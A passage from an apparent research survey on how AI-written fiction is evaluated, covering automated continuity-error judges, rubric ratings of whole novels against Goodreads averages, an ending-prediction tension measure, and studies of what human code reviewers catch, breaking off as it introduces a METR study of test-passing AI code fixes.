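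GPT-5's score works out to one error in about 88,000 words, or roughly one per novel. That is suspiciously good, and a test by Li and colleagues gives a reason to doubt it. They had a model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories, and their checker found only 550 of them, though 88% of the errors it reported were real.

Two professional writers of web novels did far worse on the same stories, finding about 14% or 17% of the errors, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. Their low scores probably reflect their working conditions more than the ability of professional writers. They earned a dollar a story and got through all 200 in two days. If the stories were anywhere near 8,000 words long, reading them all once would take over 100 hours at a normal pace. The undergraduates, who had 15 minutes for 700 words, caught 64%.

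### When the judge stops finding errors

Dividing by length is fair only if a judge finds the same share of the errors in a long story as in a short one. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found that this does not hold. They used the same 19 error types on stories of up to 100,000 words, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. At first they used one-pass evaluation, giving the judge the entire story and asking for every error. An early version of their writing system produced these results on 20 story prompts:

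| Story length | Error types found per story | Per 10,000 words | Contradictions found per story | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 3.1 | 1.47 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 words | 4.5 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 words | 5.1 | 0.50 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

The rate of error types fell by about 40% at each step. Wan and Chen argue that this happens because the judge cannot list every contradiction in so long a text and lists far fewer than there are, not because the system writes better the longer it goes on.

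That is probably right, but part of the fall comes from how the score works. Following the released code of ConStory-Bench, it counts how many of the 19 error types appear at least once. A novel with thirty wrong dates gets the same count for that type as a novel with one, and no novel can score above 19. The rate would therefore fall with length even if the judge were perfect. The number of individual contradictions has no such limit, so the fall in its rate, by 26% and then 31%, is a better guide to how much the judge was missing.

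Their remedy is to have the judge search about the same amount of text for errors at every story length. A program inserts a marker about 10,000 words before the end of the story. The judge still gets the whole text but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. At 100,000 words, the marker goes before the last 4 of 40 chapters. At 10,000 words, it goes before the first chapter, so every contradiction counts.

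A 100,000-word story split into 1,000-word passages has 4,950 pairs of passages. The window covers the 945 pairs whose later passage is among the last ten, so the judge has about a fifth as many pairs to compare but can still catch a contradiction between the last chapter and the first.

A judge can catch a continuity error in a novel only if it can still find the earlier fact in 90,000 words. To test this, Wan and Chen planted 120 contradictions in stories of four lengths, with the two conflicting statements in each up to about 101,000 words apart. The judge reported all 120 and put 119 of them in the right group. A weaker judge had found 93% of planted errors in the shorter stories and 53% in the longer ones. So the September 2026 study gives a much better picture of what models can do than Sclar and colleagues' results from early 2025, although its planted statements were blunt and easy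 to notice.

The false alarms are more worrying. The researchers also planted 24 harmless pairs of statements designed to look like contradictions. The judge reported a quarter of them as the type of contradiction they resembled and 79% as an error of some kind, usually a shift in style, since the inserted sentences did stick out.

The window also leaves errors in the middle of the book uncounted, and the end of a novel may not be typical, since it has the most earlier material to contradict. Abandoned plot threads do not fit the method, because a thread can be dropped anywhere in the story. Wan and Chen let the judge look for those across the whole story but still divided by the length of the window. As stories grew from 10,000 to 100,000 words, abandoned threads rose from 15% to 26% of the errors in the stories their system wrote with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Some of that rise comes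 from the mismatch between the two lengths.

### Two error rates for one writer

The two studies report very different error rates for models, although both count error types per 10,000 words. Scores in ConStory-Bench range from 0.11 to 3.66. With the window method, the lowest score in Wan and Chen's main results is 4.5, even though the models that wrote their stories are newer.

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it tested newer models with the original judge, o4-mini, and the original procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.66 when writing a 12,000-word story in a single attempt. In Wan and Chen's study, the same model scored 6.2, over nine times as high, when writing 10,000-word stories, also in a single attempt.

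Different prompts explain some of this gap. Wan and Chen took all their prompts from the part of ConStory-Bench that gives only a minimal plot idea, which tends to produce more errors than the other parts. *ConWriter* has only five stories of that kind at this length, and they averaged 1.32, which still leaves nearly a fivefold gap.

The rest must come mostly from the judges and their instructions. If o4-mini finds 55% of errors, as it did with the planted ones, the true rate is about 1.8 times what it reports. Natural errors are probably harder to spot than planted ones, so the real factor may be larger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, raises false alarms, and it filed each planted contradiction under about four different types on average, so it can count one mistake four times.

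The wording of the instructions also matters. Wan and Chen's window instructions told the judge to report only errors after a marker, but the researchers first used these instructions on 10,000-word stories that had no marker. When they put the marker at the start of the same stories and ran the same model, it made nearly three times as many complaints, and about the same share held up when the researchers checked by hand. The first run caught 38% of the real faults found by either run, and the second caught 91%.

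A figure such as "0.5 errors per 10,000 words" therefore depends on the judge and the instructions as well as the writer. It can help rank two writers if the judge, instructions and length stay fixed, but it is nearly useless for estimating how many mistakes a reader would find in the book.

### Records of characters, events and unkept promises

Wan and Chen's system keeps notes, as human continuity editors do. It writes a novel chapter by chapter from an outline, and instead of the earlier chapters it gets a record with three parts. The first describes each character's current situation, including what they know and own. The second lists past events that may matter later and are not in the outline. The third lists setups the story has not yet resolved, such as a planted clue, an unanswered question or a threatened confrontation. The model updates the record after each chapter, and it can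 also search or reread earlier chapters.

One version used a record, and the other had the model rewrite a running summary after every chapter. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two did equally well at 10,000 words. At 100,000 words, the summary version had 9.4 contradictions per 10,000 words in the final window and the record version had 7.2. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 11.8 and 7.2.

The summary versions introduced errors by gradually changing details. In one story, Dr Vale says she was born in 1961. The summary later gives her birth as "approximately 1963", and near the end her birth date is 6 February 1963. In another, a magic stone sings in two early chapters, the summary changes the singing to humming, and in a later chapter the stone is said to be singing for the first time in ages. That summary was 2,644 words long, so it had room for the fact, but repeated paraphrasing changed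 it. An entry in the record stays the same until the model replaces it.

The record also holds more than a summary. In one 100,000-word story, it had grown to 18,500 words. The summary with the wrong birth date was 4,278 words long.

For someone checking a novel, the list of promises may be the most useful part. A critic can show a contradiction by quoting two clashing passages, but showing that a plot thread was abandoned means quoting the promise and then checking everything after it. If the reader crosses off each promise as the book keeps it, the ones left at the end are the possible abandoned threads. In one of Wan and Chen's stories, the system opened sixteen promises and closed them all, while in the summary version the villains swore to lie in wait for the heroes and never reappeared. The evidence for a general benefit is mixed, though. At 100,000 words, the record reduced abandoned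 threads from 1.18 to 0.85 per 10,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only from 1.94 to 1.90 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

A record also preserves mistakes. In one horror story, the priest's superior is Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane from the fifth chapter on. The model wrote "Haldane" into the record, and every later chapter followed it. The system doesn't compare new entries with the earlier text unless the writer decides to look, and GPT-5.6 Luna hardly ever searched.

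Access to earlier chapters seems to matter at least as much as the notes. In tests of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20,000 words, removing the notes raised contradictions from 8.4 to 9.4 per 10,000 words. Keeping the notes but removing the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters raised the rate to 9.8.

*ConWriter* describes a system that checks each new scene against its records before the scene can change them. For every scene, it lists what must already be true, what must change and what must not happen. The system cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's error rate at 12,000 words from 0.66 to 0.33, but the test used only 20 stories, so the number of reported errors fell from about 16 to about 8.

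Chen and colleagues found no such benefit when the model could already see the whole story. They had twelve models continue interactive stories for up to 20 steps, always with the full story so far in the prompt, and added a structured record to half of the versions. Three AI judges voted on whether each step contained a contradiction, and their majority verdicts agreed with human labels about 86% of the time. For the six strongest models, the record changed the consistency score by 0.3 points out of 100, well within the margin of error. The record also made stories end earlier, partly because a failed update could stop them. Records seem to help mainly when they replace text that the model cannot see, though 20 steps is an easier test than a novel.

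A story can also be consistent because little happens in it, which leaves few facts to contradict. Chen and colleagues therefore separately scored how much each story developed. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent model, scoring 99 out of 100, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's stories developed the most. Giving each character a separate copy of the model raised the strongest models' development scores by 14.6 points on average and lowered their consistency by 2.7. Counting only contradictions would miss the gain in development, which is one reason people who rate whole novels use longer lists of criteria.

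## Rating whole novels against lists of criteria

A criteria list, or rubric, splits the judgment of a work into separate questions, such as how good a novel's plot is and how convincing its characters are, and then combines the scores. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, tested how well language models can rate real novels this way. Their dataset, LongStoryEval, covers 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025. The novels average 121,000 tokens, and the longest has 397,000. The dataset includes each novel's average Goodreads rating and a sample of its reader reviews, about 340,000 in all.

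### Eight criteria and three ways to apply them

In earlier tests of this kind, researchers chose the criteria themselves and applied them to stories averaging 2,500 tokens or less. Yang and Jin took their criteria from readers' reviews. They used a language model to list what each reader commented on, which produced over 1,000 labels, such as pacing, cliffhangers and magic systems, and then sorted the common ones into eight criteria. Five are about the book: plot and structure, characters, writing, world-building and themes. Three are about the reader's experience: emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met the expectations set up by its genre and premise.

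They then compared three procedures for scoring a book that is too long for a model to read comfortably in one go:

- **Chapter averages.** The model scores each chapter on every criterion, and the book's score is the average over the chapters. Along with each chapter, the model gets a plot summary of the earlier ones.
- **A running verdict.** The model reviews the book so far, then revises its review and scores after each new chapter. Its verdict after the last chapter is the book's score.
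- **A summary.** The model condenses the book into a plot summary of up to 1,000 words, notes on the main characters and a few excerpts that show the style. It then scores the book from those.

In every case, the model also gets the book's title, genres and premise. Yang and Jin tried one-pass evaluation too, but only on the novels that fit in a 128,000-token context window.

The comparison between the models and readers uses Kendall's rank correlation on 150 of the novels. For each of the 11,175 pairs of books, it checks whether the model and the readers rank the same book higher. The correlation is the number of pairs on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, a correlation of *τ* means they agree on a share (1 + *τ*)/2 of the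 pairs.

| Procedure | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v2.5 | Pairs GPT-4o ordered as readers did | Cost with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (shorter novels only) | 0.055 | 0.048 | 53% | – |
| Chapter averages | 0.152 | 0.151 | 58% | $416 |
| Running verdict | 0.109 | 0.116 | 55% | $499 |
| Summary | 0.134 | 0.144 | 57% | $94 |

Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right and, with 150 books, would give a correlation between about −0.11 and 0.11 in 95% of tests. So chapter averages and summaries both do better than chance. The difference between them is too small to be meaningful, and the summaries cost less than a quarter as much.

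When the model kept a running verdict, its opinion of the early chapters, good or bad, tended to last even when the quality of the later chapters was different.

### Why splitting beat reading the whole book

Models that read a novel in one pass often wrote generic reviews, even when they had to summarise the book first. This fits other evidence that models of that generation did badly on questions that depended on a whole novel.

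Averaging probably helped as well. The commercial models gave different scores each time they judged the same book, so Yang and Jin averaged five runs. For a novel with 40 chapters, five runs of the chapter method produce 200 scores on each criterion, and averaging them cancels much of the random error. This benefit comes from taking more measurements and has little to do with understanding the book better.

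The one-pass figures also come from fewer and different books, so some of the gap may be due to chance. They are good evidence that GPT-4o could not judge a novel in one pass, but weaker evidence that splitting is better in general.

Averaging chapter scores should be a poor way to judge endings. Suppose 39 chapters of a novel score 4.5 out of 5 and the last one, which ruins the story, scores 1. The average is 4.41, so the novel would rank above one whose chapters all score 4.4. The average also doesn't depend on the order of the chapters, except through whatever the model picks up from the plot summary. Yet this method did as well as the best of the others, which suggests that none of them captured much about endings.

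### What a Goodreads average measures

All of these correlations are low, partly because the models rated nearly every novel favorably. Readers gave the fantasy novel *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 and the thriller *Mind Games* 4.35. GPT-4o gave their plots 3.5 and 4.0, respectively, and the characters in both books 4.0. When scores fall in such a narrow range, small errors can change the ranking of the books. Asking the models for weaknesses as well as strengths made them too harsh.

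Disagreement between readers does not by itself explain the low figures, because an average over many readers is much steadier than any one opinion. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked people to choose the better of two short excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by a model. General readers agreed with each other barely more than by chance, with a kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Readers with a graduate degree in creative writing agreed more, with a kappa of 0.41. If the correlation between two readers is *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* readers is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.08 and 500 readers, that is 0.98.

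Under the same assumption, one ordinary reader's ratings would have a Kendall correlation of about 0.18 with the average. GPT-4o would then be nearly as good a guide to the average as a single reader. This estimate is rough because it treats kappa as a correlation and takes it from 450-word excerpts, and people may agree more about whole novels.

The Goodreads average is a stable target, but it may not measure craft. People rate books they chose because they expected to like them. Yang and Jin's paper includes a five-star review of *Reckless*, the second book in a fantasy series, by a reader who already adored the characters. Most readers who disliked the first book won't have bought the second, which raises the sequel's average whatever its quality. Trained and general readers can also prefer different writing. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained writers strongly preferred the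 human excerpts to those that models wrote from a prompt, while general readers thought the models' excerpts were better written.

The most successful judge in Yang and Jin's study was NovelCritique, a small model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) trained on 176,000 reviews of the other 450 novels. Yang and Jin corrected for the fact that people with strong opinions are more likely to write reviews (31% of those who gave one star wrote one, but only 17% of those who gave three). They also adjusted each rating for how strict the reader usually was. NovelCritique scored 0.277, which means it ordered about 64% of pairs as readers did. The same model without the training scored 0.124.

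Even after training, NovelCritique worked only from a summary and excerpts of each book. Its review of *Remedial Magic* calls the story "overly long and repetitive", which can't be judged from that material. Readers say this about similar books, and the model learned to say it too. Some of the faults it learned to identify, such as a weak heroine, may be real and visible in a summary. But some of the gain probably comes from learning which kinds of books please their readers.

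One test would be to give the model only the title, genres and premise. If it still scored close to 0.28, the summaries would be adding little. None of the comparisons in Yang and Jin's main results does this. They suggest that novelists could use the method before finishing a book, with a plot outline, character notes and a sample of the writing, and get scores close to those for the finished work. That is a reason to doubt the scores, because an outline can't show whether the novelist writes the ending well.

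### Newer judges

The models in these tests date from 2024. Rerunning LongStoryEval on current models would raise a new problem, because they may have been trained on the books and the reviews. Yang and Jin prepared a version of the test set with the names of people and places replaced, but that may not be enough, since GPT-3 still recognised Harry Potter after the characters were renamed.

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) reports a newer comparison between an automatic judge and human readers, on 15 long AI-written stories. Their overall scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.55, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of roughly 0.4, since Spearman's measure usually gives higher figures. That looks much better than the LongStoryEval result, but with 15 stories the true Spearman correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.85. The judge also scored the stories 5.7 points higher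 than people did on a 100-point scale. The human readers differed from each other by an average of 7.5 points on plot and 9 on style, more than most of the gaps between the systems they were comparing.

### Adding up the criteria

Yang and Jin let the model decide how much each criterion should count towards the overall score. The overall score matched readers' ratings no better than some of the criteria did on their own. When GPT-4o worked from summaries, its score for characters had a correlation of 0.178 with readers' ratings, against 0.134 for its overall score. NovelCritique's score for emotional impact did as well as its overall score. Choosing the best of eight criteria after seeing the results exaggerates how good that criterion is, but the other seven clearly added little.

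This is probably because the criteria overlap. A judge who enjoys a book tends to mark up its plot, characters and prose together, so scores on eight criteria may mostly reflect one overall opinion. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, tried to prevent this by having models score stories on 14 criteria of creative writing one at a time. They dropped one of their three judges because it gave the top mark of 10 in 93% of cases. Its scores were the least correlated across criteria, but with so little variation this wasn't good evidence that it judged each criterion separately. The other two judges agreed only weakly, at 0.206 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

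It is also hard to tell from such scores which criteria matter to readers. Yang and Jin concluded that plot and characters matter most, and that writing and world-building matter least, perhaps because most novels are about equally good at them. But a low correlation between a model's scores and readers' ratings could also mean that the model is bad at judging the criterion. GPT-4o's scores for writing had a correlation of 0.045 with readers' ratings when it saw only excerpts, and 0.102 when it saw every chapter. NovelCritique's scores for writing had a correlation of 0.241, close to its 0.271 for plot. So at least part of the weak result for writing came from how well the models judged it.

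Other researchers fix the weights in advance. Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026), in *From Personas to Plot*, had GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rate stories of up to 100 pages at the story, chapter and sentence levels, and gave the three levels equal weight. A story that loses 30 points at the story level because its plot is incoherent therefore loses only 10 overall.

The same two judges also wrote editorial complaints about each story, but the number of complaints did not track the scores. On 20-page stories, Claude Opus 4.7 writing alone drew 208 complaints per story and scored 76.8, while StoryBox, a system that uses several AI agents, drew 105 and scored 76.0. Ho and colleagues checked a sample of the judges' assessments and found over 80% of them justified. However, this is a weaker test than ranking the stories independently and checking whether the order matches.

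Any weighted average lets strength in one place make up for failure in another. A novel that scores 4.5 on seven criteria and 1 on plot averages 4.06, which beats a novel that scores 4 on everything. Using the lowest score instead of the average would fix that case, but it would also give a good comic novel a low score for thin world-building. How much a weakness matters depends on what else is in the book, so the criteria depend on each other, as the chapters do.

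### Measuring tension by guessing the ending

EQ-Bench Creative Writing is a widely used rubric for short stories, with 22 criteria scored by Claude Sonnet 4. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it on fiction from *The New Yorker*, two collections of amateur stories and stories by leading models. The *New Yorker* stories averaged 78.6 out of 100 and the amateur collections 60.9 and 45.8, but stories that GPT-5.2 wrote in a single attempt averaged 83.8. Sui and colleagues found this implausible and argued that the rubric neglects tension. Eight of the 22 criteria do touch on tension, such as whether a story is engaging or unsurprising, and GPT-5.2's stories scored better than *The New Yorker*'s on those too.

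Their alternative, called 100-Endings, uses no list of criteria. After each sentence, except in the first tenth of the story and at the very end, a model reads the story so far and makes 100 separate predictions of how it will end. A second model checks each prediction against what actually happens. The share of wrong predictions is the tension at that point, and the average over all points is the story's score. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a woman home and she shows him her apartment. With 91% of the story told, 45 of the 100 predictions were still wrong, including one in which he pulls her to him.

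| Stories | Average share of wrong predictions | In the last fifth of the story |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Amateurs, curated collection | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| Amateurs, uncurated collection | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 |

The models revealed their endings early. When Sui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan, before writing, what each scene would reveal and withhold, its average score rose from 0.606 to 0.749.

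Much of the evidence for the measure is that it ranks *The New Yorker*'s stories first. This assumes that those stories really are better, which is reasonable, but general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study might not have agreed.

In the small direct test against readers, five humanities scholars rated six stories for tension. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the measure, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 1. The story with the highest share of wrong predictions (0.865) got an average rating of 2.6 out of 5, and the story with the lowest (0.449) got 2.4.

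The second model, which decides whether a prediction came true, is another weak point. It is told to accept a prediction that gets the general direction right, while the people who checked its work had to require the specific event. In the late parts of stories, those people agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.495), but the model agreed with them much less (0.271). *The New Yorker* and the models are also furthest apart there. The gap is too large for random mistakes to explain, but a bias could explain some of it, for example if the second model handles quiet, ambiguous endings differently from tidy ones.

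Even a perfect forecaster would measure only part of what makes an ending good, because a story that ends with a random disaster would get an excellent score. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that unpredictability is necessary for tension but not sufficient.

Elkins (2026) argues in *The AI-Fiction Paradox* that events in good fiction should be surprising when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. A reader of *Pride and Prejudice* can guess early on that Elizabeth will marry Darcy, so forecasting the ending would reveal little tension. The reader is uncertain about how they could come to love each other. When Darcy's letter changes Elizabeth's mind, the reader can look back and see that Wickham had been evasive all along. 100-Endings does not test for this, which would mean starting from the ending and asking whether the earlier chapters prepared for it.

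The measure also does not extend to novels. Sui and colleagues tested it only on stories of up to 5,000 words. They expect that nearly every prediction from a novel's opening chapters would be wrong, so the measure would do little to distinguish good novels from bad ones. They suggest a version that works chapter by chapter.

Emotional arcs are a way of measuring the shape of a full-length novel. Elkins and Jon Chun, who have studied them since 2018, use software to estimate how positive or negative each passage is, then smooth the results into a curve that runs from the first page to the last. Because the curve keeps the passages in order, these local scores add up to a global property of the book. In Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, the peaks and valleys belong to different characters but together form a single arc. The curve doesn't show whether the book is good. Elkins also reports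 Chun's finding that models which classify short texts with over 97% accuracy are much less stable when they recover the arc of a long narrative.

### People have trouble too

Human ratings of whole books are the obvious standard for checking any of these methods, but they are hard to get. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) used ten models to generate 325 books averaging 49,000 words, and asked ten volunteers to rate ten of the books. To keep the work manageable, the volunteers judged each book from five sampled passages. They answered five questions about each passage and five about the book overall, including how surprising its ending was.

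The raters' agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shetty and colleagues blamed the subjective questions and the difficulty of following such long texts. They also noted that 70% of ratings were within one point of each other on the five-point scale. That is not very reassuring, since two people who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would be within one point 78% of the time.

Shetty and colleagues say they meant only to confirm that the books were reasonable. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), which used the same five-passage method on books in several languages, calls it a limited assessment. The average of 4.3 out of 5 for the coherence of individual passages is some evidence that the passages were coherent, but the 3.8 for whole books is much harder to interpret because the volunteers had seen so little of them.

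### Whether merit can be listed

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a list of criteria could ever be enough, so better judges and more patient readers might not settle the matter. Frank Sibley argued in the essay *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that it could not, at least for qualities such as being graceful, moving or tightly knit. These qualities depend on features anyone can point out, such as the curve of a vase or the length of a chapter, but no list of such features guarantees them, because a slight change can destroy them. Seeing that a vase is graceful takes taste as well as observation. Sibley allowed that features can rule a quality out, so a painting entirely in pale pastels can't be gaudy.

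Monroe Beardsley's *On the Generality of Critical Reasons* (1962) argues that a few criteria, such as unity, complexity and intensity, are general: more of one, with no loss in the others, always makes a work better. Beardsley was replying to philosophers who had argued that a reason for praising one work need not count in favour of any other. He held that whether other qualities improve a work depends on what they are combined with. For example, a touch of humour can heighten the tension in one play and ruin it in another.

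The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Sibley's essay is about the step from plain features to aesthetic qualities and Beardsley's is about the step from those qualities to overall merit. In a later essay, Sibley accepted that qualities such as elegance generally count in a work's favour, though they can become faults when they clash with the rest of it.

Yang and Jin's results are little evidence for or against Sibley's claim, because their criteria include how well the author drew the characters, and a judge needs taste to assess that. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that makes a distinction similar to Sibley's. It uses fixed rules for three layers of observable features and a language model for three layers of interpretation, which cover the cultural, emotional and philosophical sides of a story.

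The share of wrong predictions in 100-Endings is closer to a plain feature, and it varies widely among stories published by the same magazine. Lyudmila Petrushevskaya's "Poor Girl" scores 0.925, while Joy Williams's "The Fellow" scores 0.403, well below the average for the models. If both are good stories, a good story need not be highly unpredictable. Sibley would expect this, but the result concerns only one feature, and his claim covers every possible list.

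One could test Beardsley's claim by raising one quality of a story, holding the others steady and asking readers whether the story got better. Sui and colleagues came close to this with a planning method that made the models' endings harder to predict without significantly changing their EQ-Bench scores. But they asked the human annotators only about tension and told them to ignore whether a story was good overall.

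For now, it may be more useful to measure a novel's qualities separately and let the reader judge the whole. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey of research on AI and storytelling, recommends better measures of individual attributes of a narrative over a single benchmark for quality. Sibley thought that critics work in a similar way, drawing attention to a line or a scene until other people can see the quality for themselves. A low score for an ending can prompt an editor to reread the chapters that were supposed to prepare for it, even if the editor doesn't know how much the ending should count toward an overall score.

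## What reviewers of single code changes catch and miss

Programmers can answer many questions about a program by running it, while a novel's editor can only read the book. Software teams mostly leave the remaining questions, such as whether the program will stay easy to change, to code review. Code review is a local check because a reviewer examines one change at a time. For decades, researchers have studied what it finds.

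### How code review works

A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change to one or more colleagues for review. GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, calls this a pull request. Automated checks, such as the program's tests, usually run first. A reviewer then sees a list of the changed files and the lines the author added and removed. The reviewer can comment on particular lines, and the author replies or revises the code. This continues until the reviewers approve the change and it becomes part of the shared program (is "merged"), or until someone abandons it.

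Code review used to involve more people and more steps. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to 1976, when Michael Fagan described formal inspections with assigned roles, checklists and a meeting. Fagan reported that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing began. Later research showed that reviewers found most defects while preparing alone, and teams gradually dropped the meetings. A modern reviewer usually works alone, looking at the changed lines, and has to look up the rest of the program separately.

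### What reviewers comment on

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 reviews by students. About 75% of the findings had no effect on what the program visibly did, but concerned problems that would make the code harder to understand or modify later, such as a misleading name or a function in the wrong module. These problems matter a great deal in a program with a long life. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same things, in which adding a feature to the badly structured one took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer.

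Three other studies also found that faulty behaviour makes up a minority of what reviewers raise. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified over 1,400 changes that authors made to code under review. The other two studies come from Microsoft. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) sorted 570 comments by topic, and *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported figures from the company's own tools.

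| Study | What it counted | Faulty behaviour | Ease of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | 388 findings | about 20% | over 70% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | 371 findings | 13% | over 70% |
| *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* | over 1,400 changes | about 25% | about 75% |
| Bacchelli and Bird | 570 comments | 14% | 29% |
| Czerwonka and colleagues | comments at Microsoft | about 15% | at least 50% |

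The percentages differ partly because comments include questions and replies, while the findings of Mäntylä and Lassenius are problems that reviewers reported.

These figures are all shares of what reviewers raised, so they don't show how many bugs reviewers missed. The programmers at the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied had already tried their code before the review, which left fewer faults to find. Mäntylä and Lassenius also mention an earlier estimate that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects. So the title of Czerwonka and colleagues' paper overstates the case, although their figures suggest that reviewers spend most of their effort on things other than finding bugs.

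Many review comments on maintenance are about small things rather than design. The 165 maintenance comments in Bacchelli and Bird's sample were about coding practices, unused code and readability. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and only six were about anything high-level. One developer described reviewers who commented on formatting but missed problems with security or how the program organised its data.

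Reviewers at the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied did better on structure, which accounted for 55% of their maintenance findings. Some of these findings were about moving functions to another module or creating a new module. It helped that most of the reviewers worked on the same part of the program as the code's author, and that they reviewed whole tasks of 100 to 5,000 lines.

Reviewers seem to do much better when they know the code. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey of 873 programmers, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said people who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. Czerwonka and colleagues found that programmers considered only 33% of comments on their changes useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the program, but 67% by the reviewer's third time there.

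Czerwonka and colleagues also found that comments became less useful once a change touched 20 or more files. Small changes are easier to review well, but they reveal little of the design.

### Problems that no single change contains

Some design problems, such as a new function that does five unrelated jobs, are visible in the changed lines. Others are visible only when someone compares the change with the rest of the program or with years of earlier changes.

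Suppose an online shop's invoicing module has a ten-line function that adds tax to a price and rounds the result. A programmer working on refunds needs the same calculation and copies it. A year later, a third programmer writes another version for the sales reports. Its reviewer sees ten correct lines that pass their tests, but doesn't see the other two versions. When the tax rules change, someone updates the invoices and refunds but doesn't know about the reports, so the totals stop matching.

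A reviewer who remembered the other two functions could have prevented this duplication. It would have been easy to show, since anyone can see that three short functions do the same job. Even so, the remedy isn't obvious from the third change alone. Copying ten lines was reasonable at the time, and combining the three versions means editing two modules that the third programmer never touched.

Some problems can't be traced to any single change. If fifty programmers each add one sensible exception to the same file, it may become so tangled that everyone avoids editing it, but no reviewer could have pointed to the change that ruined it. Software engineers call this kind of decay architecture erosion, and automated metrics can track some of it.

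Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022), in *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews*, looked for signs of architecture erosion in the reviews of Nova and Neutron, two large projects in the cloud computing platform OpenStack. Of the roughly 309,000 comments that reviewers and code authors wrote between 2014 and 2018, they read the 20,211 that contained words such as "layer", "duplicated" or "dependency", along with 1,063 others chosen at random. They found 502 that raised a problem with the architecture. The most common problems were code that broke the intended design (75 discussions), duplicated functions (73), and modules that depended on each other in a circle (56). One reviewer wrote that a piece of code "is duplicated in the other module" and suggested a shared version.

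Li and colleagues report that 2.4% of the comments they read raised a problem with the architecture, but they had used keywords to pick out the comments most likely to do so. Among the comments they sampled at random from those without keywords, only 7 of 1,063 raised one. Applying that rate to all the comments without keywords gives about 1,900 more, so roughly 0.8% of all comments raised a problem with the architecture, and the keyword search probably missed about four out of five of these. Because the estimate relies on only seven comments, the true percentage could be from about 0.4% to 1.4%.

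When reviewers did raise such a problem, the author usually dealt with it. Of the 361 changes in the study that were later merged, 312 had the problem fixed. Li and colleagues put the overall share of problems addressed at 89.6%, but that counts 111 abandoned changes as addressed. Of those, 79 had failed automated checks, so the reviewer's comment may have had little to do with why they were abandoned.

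Complaints about architecture also became rarer over the five years. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the design was becoming more stable, but the reviewers may also have been noticing fewer problems. Li and colleagues suggest that reviewers seldom discuss architecture because they concentrate on the submitted code and may not know the overall design well. Some discussions treated a design problem as an ordinary bug.

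*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measures how often reviewers refer to the rest of the program. It covers 92,042 human comments on changes that AI agents had written, from 2,034 projects on GitHub. An automated check flagged 6.5% of the comments as naming a function, file or other item that already existed outside the change. One reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function", which pointed the agent to a file it hadn't touched. The check missed about 40% of such comments, and about a fifth of its flags were wrong, so the real share is probably nearer 9%.

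These references were more common in larger projects. The odds of a reference rose by about 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, and human-written changes showed a similar pattern. But the increase came mainly between small and medium-sized projects, and above 1,500 files the data were too imprecise to show a trend. Farrag's method also can't count the existing functions that reviewers failed to mention, and larger programs have more functions to overlook.

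Farrag cites earlier research in which developers discussed the architectural effects of only about a third of the changes that significantly altered a program's modules.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much human reviewers find to object to in code that passes automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, an AI model gets the problem report and the program, then writes a fix, which succeeds if it passes the tests.

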